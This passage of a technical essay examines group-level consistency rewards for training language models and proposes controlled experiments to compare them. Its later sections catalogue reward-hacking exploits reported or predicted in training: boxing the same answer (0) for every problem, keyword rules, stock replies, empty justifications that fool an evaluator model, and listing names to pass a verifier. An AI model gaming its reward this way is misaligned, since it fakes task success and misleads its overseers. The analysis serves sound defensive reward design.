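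The result is less precise than the table suggests. A language model wrote the reference reasons, so the judge loses credit for giving a valid reason that the reference missed. The models trained on reasons also had an advantage, because their reward measured much the same thing as the test. And the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict. But there is a sign that the drift does real harm. Training on the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where differences in style can mislead the judge.

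An all-correct reward would address this problem only indirectly. If the model prefers longer responses, the designer can add a variant in which the worse response is longer, so that preference leads to a wrong verdict. But the reward can't penalise a bad reason that never produces a wrong answer in the group.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, try to reward sound reasoning without any variants of the prompt. Their method, GC²PO, divides each solution into steps. After each step it slightly changes the model's internal representation and measures how much the predicted distribution over answers moves. If q is the original distribution and q′ the changed one, the stability score is the average of

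exp(−‖q − q′‖² / τ),

where τ sets how strictly the score penalises changes. A second score is higher when the representation stays large under such changes, so that empty but stable steps don't do well. The total for a step in a solution with L steps is

(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)/L + 0.8 · (stability + 0.9 · size).

This reward is computed separately for each sample, and it can rank a stable but wrong solution above a correct one. In a solution with five steps, a right answer adds 0.2 to the score of each step, the same as a 0.25 increase in stability. Wang and colleagues want to credit sound reasoning that ends in a small error, but a stable solution built on a mistake would get the same credit.

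GC²PO averaged 55.9% across six mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 71.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO averaged 52.4% and 69.6%, and the best of the other methods averaged 53.7% and 70.9%. These accuracy gains are useful, but they don't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. A small change to an internal representation may have little in common with an added sentence or a reordered problem.

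### A fair test

No published experiment seems to compare a threshold reward with a per-sample reward on identical variants. Jiang and Zhai ran a similar experiment. They trained one model with GRPO on correctness alone and another with an added bonus for agreement between versions of a problem, then tested both on relations left out of training. The bonus brought no consistent improvement over two random seeds, though two seeds are too few to rule out a modest effect. In the ablation of PS-GRPO, by contrast, a bonus for similar answers to paraphrases raised accuracy, and strict pairing in *The Art of Interrogation* brought a one-point gain. None of these three results tests a threshold reward.

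A direct test needs at least three training runs, which start from the same model and use the same underlying problems.

| Run | Training prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Original problems only | Per-sample |
| Variants | All variants | Per-sample |
| Joint | All variants | All-correct |

Comparing Originals with Variants measures the effect of the data, and comparing Variants with Joint measures the effect of the reward. All three runs should use equal compute. If the Variants and Joint runs sample eight answers to each of four variants, the Originals run should answer each original 32 times, in four separate groups of eight. With fewer answers it would get less training, and with a single group of 32 it would have a less noisy baseline. The researchers should also count tokens, since one reward may lead to longer answers than another.

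The Joint run needs one of the estimators designed for variant groups, with a normalization that doesn't cancel the weights. The researchers should use the same normalization in every run but tune the learning rate separately for each run. When the model solves each of four variants 75% of the time, each variant's weight is 0.42 under the all-correct reward and 1 under the per-sample reward, so using the same learning rate would put the Joint run at a disadvantage. The model should also already solve the problems fairly often, because at 20% per variant almost no set would earn the all-correct reward.

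A fourth run could apply the all-correct reward to random groups of four unrelated prompts. If it did as well as the Joint run, the benefit would come from stricter scoring and not from the relation between the variants.

The test set should contain kinds of change that none of the runs trained on, because a model that has learned to handle paraphrases could pass a test of new paraphrases without being robust to anything else. For instance, researchers could train on paraphrases, changed numbers and irrelevant sentences, then test on reordered facts and reversed relations. They could then swap the two sets and repeat the experiment to see whether the result depends on which changes were used for training.

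Researchers need to sample many answers to each test variant to estimate both the average accuracy and how much accuracy varies between variants. The all-correct score alone would also reflect random mistakes. In Jiang and Zhai's study, GPT-4.1 was right 73.1% of the time on lists of 1,024 people. It was right on both versions of a problem 56.8% of the time, slightly more than the 53.4% expected if its errors were independent.

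The comparison also needs several random seeds. If the scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two rewards' mean scores has a standard error of one point with two seeds per reward and 0.63 points with five. Five seeds per reward would therefore be enough to detect a two-point difference with reasonable confidence, but not a one-point difference.

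If the four premises are right, the Joint run should show less variance between variants than the Variants run on kinds of change not seen in training, without losing accuracy on the original problems. If Joint did better only on the kinds of change used in training, that would suggest the model had learned those changes. If Variants and Joint did equally well and both beat Originals, a designer could keep the variants and drop the all-correct reward.

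## How group rewards can be gamed

A model games a reward when it earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. A group-level reward makes some shortcuts useless, because a model that fails on one variant can lose the reward for the whole group. It also creates new ways to game the reward, which depend on how the designer defines and checks success. Researchers have seen some of these in training, while others follow only from how the reward is calculated. GRPO can also reward an answer for lowering the scores of the others in its group, but that fault comes from its estimator, and the method of Gao and colleagues corrects it.

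### Answers that agree without being right

If none of the changes in a variant group should affect the answer, a model can earn the full agreement reward by replying "True" to every question, regardless of its content. The strict pairing in *The Art of Interrogation* doesn't prevent this, because identical answers match under any pairing.

When a change reverses the correct answer, a model can't get both versions right by always giving the same reply, but a slightly more complex rule can still give correct answers after some of these changes. Suppose a photo shows a cup and a lamp, and the question is "Is the cup left of the lamp?" A model that says True whenever the question contains "left" and False otherwise will say True here. The table shows how this rule does on altered copies.

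| Change | New question | Rule's answer | The two answers should | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "left" with "right" | Is the cup right of the lamp? | False | differ | passes |
| Mirror the photo | Is the cup left of the lamp? | True | differ | fails |
| Swap the objects | Is the lamp left of the cup? | True | differ | fails |
| Mirror and swap | Is the lamp left of the cup? | True | match | passes |
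| All three changes | Is the lamp right of the cup? | False | differ | passes |

This rule would earn the full reward if the designer only replaced words or always made all three changes together. If each change occurs independently half the time, the rule passes half the checks, no better than guessing.

But a low score can change a model only if its answers still vary. If the model already follows the rule every time, all its answers to one version are identical, so either every pair passes or every pair fails, and GRPO's advantages are zero.

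A model can also pass every check by getting every answer backwards. The three reversals produce eight versions of the problem, and only the right answers and their exact opposites are consistent across all eight. But a model has to look at the photo to get everything backwards, so training is much less likely to produce this than a constant reply. A few labelled photos would show whether the answers are backwards.

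### The boxed zero

Constant answers arise in practice. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models by majority voting, which uses the most common of eight answers to a question as that question's label. The program reads each answer from a box at the end of the model's solution. In one example, the model correctly simplified a nested fraction to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then wrote that the answer was 0 and boxed it. If all eight solutions box 0, they all match the majority and earn the full reward.

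Zhang and colleagues measured what else the model lost. The next table shows Qwen3-4B-Base before and after its training collapsed, under a majority-voting reward and a low-entropy reward. The low-entropy reward favours text that the model is confident about.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | CRUX (code) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, before | 73.4% | 64.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
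| Majority voting, after | 2.8% | 4.9% | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| Low entropy, before | 76.6% | 82.8% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| Low entropy, after | 2.8% | 2.4% | 31.8% | 28.1% |

The majority-voting reward ruined the boxed answers but left the model's other abilities nearly intact. Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat the same few tokens on every kind of task, so the damage was wider.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the most likely answer to a question towards a probability of 1, even if that answer is wrong. The proof doesn't explain how the same wrong answer takes over every question. This probably happens because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so when an answer such as 0 wins the vote on one question, training also makes it more likely on the others. Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026)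 cites several more reports of it, but tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification.

### What rephrasing the question changed

Under ordinary majority voting, every answer helps to choose its own label. If two of eight answers are 0 and the other six all differ, 0 becomes the label and both zeros earn a reward. As a remedy, *Co-rewarding* uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. The two zeros then earn a reward only if 0 also wins the vote on the other wording.

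This makes the model less likely to settle on a wrong answer by chance, but a model that boxes 0 for both wordings still earns the full reward.

The results fit that account. Training stayed stable on MATH (7,500 problems) but still collapsed on DAPO-14k (about 14,100). Zhang and colleagues suggest that it collapsed because the rephrasings of DAPO-14k differed too little from the originals. Rephrasing raised sentence complexity, as scored by a judge model, by 9.1% on MATH and 4.2% on DAPO-14k, and vocabulary complexity by 4.8% and 2.0%. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it.

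An ablation on MATH separates the effect of exchanging labels from the effect of having more questions. The scores below are averages over four math benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on the original wording only | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Voting on both wordings separately | 59.8% | 40.0% |
| Each wording supplies the other's label | 60.3% | 40.9% |

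More than half of the gain came from adding the rephrased questions, and exchanging the labels added only 0.5 and 0.9 points. The comparison may understate the value of exchanging labels, since Zhang and colleagues appear to report results from before the collapse for methods that collapsed.

A second version of *Co-rewarding* keeps the original wording but takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the copy keeps about 99% of its parameters early in training and about 99.99% near the end. This version stayed stable on both datasets. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k, it averaged 61.3% on the same four benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for exchanging labels and 65.0% for training on the correct answers.

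The slow copy delays the feedback between a model's answers and its labels, so an error pattern that appears at one step barely affects the labels at the next. But if the copy also started answering 0 to every problem, boxing 0 would again earn the full reward, so stability over a few hundred steps doesn't guarantee stability over many thousands.

### Replies that are easy to match

A model can game a reward for similar text even when the designer isn't looking for a single final answer. "Maya has 19 pencils left" and "She keeps 19 pencils" are both right but share only two words, while two replies of "19 pencils" match completely. The reward therefore encourages short, standard phrasing before it encourages any particular content. A model that always gave the same stock reply, such as "It depends on several factors", would earn the maximum on every question.

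The paraphrase experiments described earlier seem to show a mild form of this. Replies were shorter and more uniform, but they did not collapse into one stock reply.

*Two is better than one* tested a related reward, the model's confidence in its own text. When this was the only reward, the model's replies shrank to templates of about 100 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on a single internal reward ended up with 0% accuracy on GSM8K. Combining confidence with agreement between final answers worked better, but training still degenerated at around step 240. With an added penalty on changing the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety, the model still had about 89% of its best GSM8K score when the runs ended at step 340.

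Correct answers are the most direct protection, if the designer has them. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability c on each of two wordings, and its wrong answers never match. Its expected agreement is c². If the designer adds λ points for each right answer, the model earns c² + λc per answer, while a constant answer that is almost never right earns about 1. Honest attempts earn more when

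λ > (1 − c²)/c.

With equal weights (λ = 1), this requires an accuracy above 62%. At 30% accuracy, λ would have to be about 3. An accuracy term of fixed size therefore protects least on hard questions, where the constant answer is most advantageous. Training won't necessarily find the constant answer, though. The paraphrase experiments weighted similarity and correctness equally on MuSiQue, where the model started at 8% exact match, and both accuracy and agreement rose.

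A small number of labels may be enough to prevent gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model answers questions about each solution, and the reward depends on its answers. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model being trained had learned to write empty justifications, such as claims that its answer was "the only logical conclusion", which led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This is surprising, because a trick that worked on the other 99% would still earn almost the full reward, so it would be good to repeat the result before relying on it.

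### How much a limit on drift can do

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also keep a stock reply rare. For fixed rewards, one can calculate how strong this penalty has to be. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate the standard result that the best policy under a penalty of strength β is

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a stock reply once in 1,000 attempts. The stock reply earns 1, and every other reply earns 0.6. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the stock reply is as likely after training as all the others combined when e^(0.4/β) is about 1,000, or β ≈ 0.058. With a weaker penalty, the trained model gives the stock reply more than half the time.

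*Two is better than one* used a general drift penalty of 0.005, far below this value, and also needed the targeted penalty. The comparison is rough because real agreement rewards change as the model changes, and programs differ in how they average the penalty over tokens. Raising β enough to suppress a rare stock reply would also hold back a rare correct solution, because the formula treats replies with the same starting probability and reward alike.

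### A variant that the model can give up

A model can earn a threshold reward that requires three right answers out of four without solving the hardest variant, as policy A does. This follows from the arithmetic, but no published training run seems to have tested it on variant groups. The closest observed case is the small Qwen3 model that sometimes learned only the easier of two constraints under partial credit.

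Designers may still want this slack to allow for grading mistakes. But when each kind of change appears only once, one grading mistake looks the same as complete failure on one kind of change.

Including two variants of each kind helps distinguish a grading mistake from a consistent failure on one kind. Suppose the group has two original wordings, two paraphrases, two versions with changed numbers and two with irrelevant sentences, and the reward requires seven right answers out of eight. A model that answers all eight correctly still gets the reward if one answer is misgraded, but a model that always fails on irrelevant sentences gets at most six right and no reward. A model that solves each variant 75% of the time gets the reward 37% of the time, compared with 32% when it needs four out of four, though each group now takes twice as many answers.

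Drawing different kinds of change for each group wouldn't solve the problem on its own. As long as a kind of change appears at most once per group, the model can fail it every time and stay within the allowed number of failures.

### Variants that the model can recognise

An all-correct reward allows no wrong answers, but a model can still earn it by learning how the designer makes the variants. If every irrelevant sentence starts with "The shop closes", the model can learn to skip sentences about shops. If the changed-number versions all come from one template, it can learn to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third whenever a question is about Maya's pencils.

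If the set of variants is fixed, the model doesn't need a rule because it can memorise the answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show how quickly this can happen under ordinary per-sample rewards. They trained models repeatedly on the same eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 99% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

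In another experiment, they replaced up to 90% of the stored answers with wrong ones. The Llama model's training reward followed nearly the same curve each time, which suggests that the model was memorising whatever answer earned the reward. Putting several wordings of a problem in a group would do little to prevent this, because the wordings usually share one answer.

Changing the numbers in a problem makes memorised answers useless, but a model can still use a rule that fits every problem built from the same template. To prevent this, the wording and the kinds of change have to vary too.

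### Generating new paraphrases during training

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in two stages to write such paraphrases for factual questions.

1. In the first stage, a paraphrase earns a reward for keeping the meaning of the question and for differing from the other paraphrases in its sample group. If a judge model finds that the meaning has changed, the reward is zero.
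2. In the second stage, another model answers the paraphrase. The generator earns up to two extra points if that model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly in the original wording, and nothing if it gets it right.

The table compares paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on common misconceptions. A diversity near 1 means very different wording.

| Source of the paraphrases | Meaning kept | Diversity |
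|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| After the first stage | 80.4% | 0.86 |
| After both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 96.4% | 0.88 |

Some models may rarely change the meaning of a text because they barely change its wording, as with Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V3 seems to change the wording while keeping the meaning, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own paraphrases.

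Even if 87.5% of new paraphrases keep the original meaning, all the paraphrases in a group of four would do so only 59% of the time. That is too low for an all-correct reward, so a designer has to discard those that change the meaning before forming the group.

The paraphrases that passed the check were difficult for many models. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of single paraphrases of questions it had originally answered correctly. With five paraphrases per question, it failed on at least one for 26.0% of questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose mistakes had trained the generator, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. Some of these failures may be random errors unrelated to the wording.

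If GPT-5's failures were independent, at least one of five paraphrases would make it fail about 41% of the time. The observed rate is lower, which suggests that failures cluster on certain questions, so adding more paraphrases of every question helps less than it would if failures were independent. Yu and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on the paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions. This result supports training on the paraphrases, but it doesn't test a group-level reward.

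### Checking that the meaning survived

A generator that is rewarded when another model fails can easily cheat by changing the meaning of the question, so the reward needs a reliable check on meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used a strict check in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. Three different language models examined each paraphrase of an instruction, and a single objection was enough to discard it. On a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged as changing the meaning. It also removed 17 of the 185 that people had accepted, which matters little when paraphrases are easy to produce.

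People had flagged one of the 169 paraphrases that passed. At that rate, about 5% of groups of eight would still contain a changed question.

The remaining errors matter more as the trained model improves. Suppose one paraphrase in eight changes the meaning and the filter misses one in 25 of those, so 0.5% of all paraphrases are undetected errors. If the model fails on 10% of the valid paraphrases, undetected errors make up about 5% of its apparent failures. If it fails on only 1%, they make up more than a third. A generator rewarded for apparent failures would then increasingly learn to change the meaning in ways the filter misses.

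No published experiment seems to compare fixed with freshly generated variants under a group-level reward. The closest evidence is from *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The researchers edited only the style or format of the preferred response and gave less weight to examples where this changed the model's preference. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4% when they calculated the weights once, before training, but rose to 73.1% when they kept recalculating them. They prepared all the edited texts in advance, so the result supports tracking which edits currently fool a model but doesn't test the effect of writing new ones.

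### When the grader is wrong about a right answer

Even with good variants, grading errors add up across a group. If the grader has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each correct answer, a group of eight correct answers passes with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so it loses its reward 34% of the time. Requiring only seven of the eight to pass would reduce this to 6%, and the design with two variants of each kind helps here.

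Grading errors are often correlated. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" every time the stored answer is "1/2". If all eight variants share that answer, the whole group always fails, and sampling more answers doesn't help. Fewer groups lose their reward than with independent errors, but those groups never provide a learning signal unless the model also learns to write "1/2". Designers can check for this by looking for groups in which the model gives the same answer to every variant and the grader rejects them all.

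Graders that read the question add another source of error, because their scores can change with its wording. Jeung and colleagues tested models that watch a recording of a robot and score its progress towards a written goal. They reworded the goal for each recording in about nine ways on average. When the rewordings switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, GPT-5.1 scored at least one wording as a failure and another as a success for 30% of the recordings. The figure was 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% for RoboReward-4B, a small model trained for this task.

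An all-correct reward over such wordings would often penalize a robot for the grader's sensitivity to language. When the paraphrases are meant to be equivalent, a simple precaution is to show the model the reworded goal in training but always give the grader the original.

### When several passes stop an exploit

Graders also accept wrong answers. Requiring success on eight variants instead of one can make this kind of exploit much harder, depending on where the exploit fails. The table compares three exploits with a sound method that gives the right answer 80% of the time on each variant.

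| Method | Mean reward | All eight accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method, 80% on each variant | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Exploit that always works on seven variants and never on the eighth | 0.875 | 0 |
| Exploit that works 90% of the time on each variant | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Exploit that always works | 1 | 1 |

The all-correct reward eliminates the exploit that always fails on one variant, but it makes the other two more rewarding relative to the sound method. The exploit that always works earns 1.25 times as much as the sound method under the mean reward and about 6 times as much under the all-correct reward. Requiring more passes therefore does not protect against an answer that the grader accepts on every variant.

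*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a case where a second check does help. A model has to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The grader only checks whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the examples. Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name, which explains nothing. The researchers exposed these answers by checking them again on a version of the task with the same logical structure but different names, where a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails.

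Requiring the same answer to pass both checks exposes the exploit. If the model could write a new answer for each version, as in most of the group rewards discussed so far, it could list the new names each time and pass every check, no matter how many variants it was given.

### Exploits that spread between prompts

Li and colleagues studied how exploits spread when each answer is rewarded separately. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the correct product and one specific wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of grading errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong.

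When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. The share averaged 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, and accuracy reached only 84%. The rise to 16% is uncertain, because one of the ten runs reached 56% and the median was 11%. But with a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points.

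This happens because the problems share parameters. The wrong answer becomes more likely on every problem when the grader accepts it on one, and less likely when the grader rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. Adding variants on which an exploit fails can therefore suppress the exploit even under a per-sample reward, at least in a model this small.

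This also suggests which grading errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. They recommend focusing on wrong answers that the model already gives to many prompts. The boxed 0 would be an obvious candidate.

Independent regrading can show when a model has learned to exploit its grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. When the training reward came from a grader the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, GPT-4o's scores eventually dropped sharply below that reward. This did not happen with a rule-based grader or with one that lacked the fine-tuning.

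Finding the fault before training saves work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the grader with answers designed to expose defects, such as programs that print the expected output without implementing the function. For a group-level reward, a designer could similarly test whole policies, such as one that always answers 0, one that answers True whenever the input contains "left", one that repeats a stock sentence, and one that fails on a single kind of change. If any of these earns more than the untrained model, the designer should change the reward before training.
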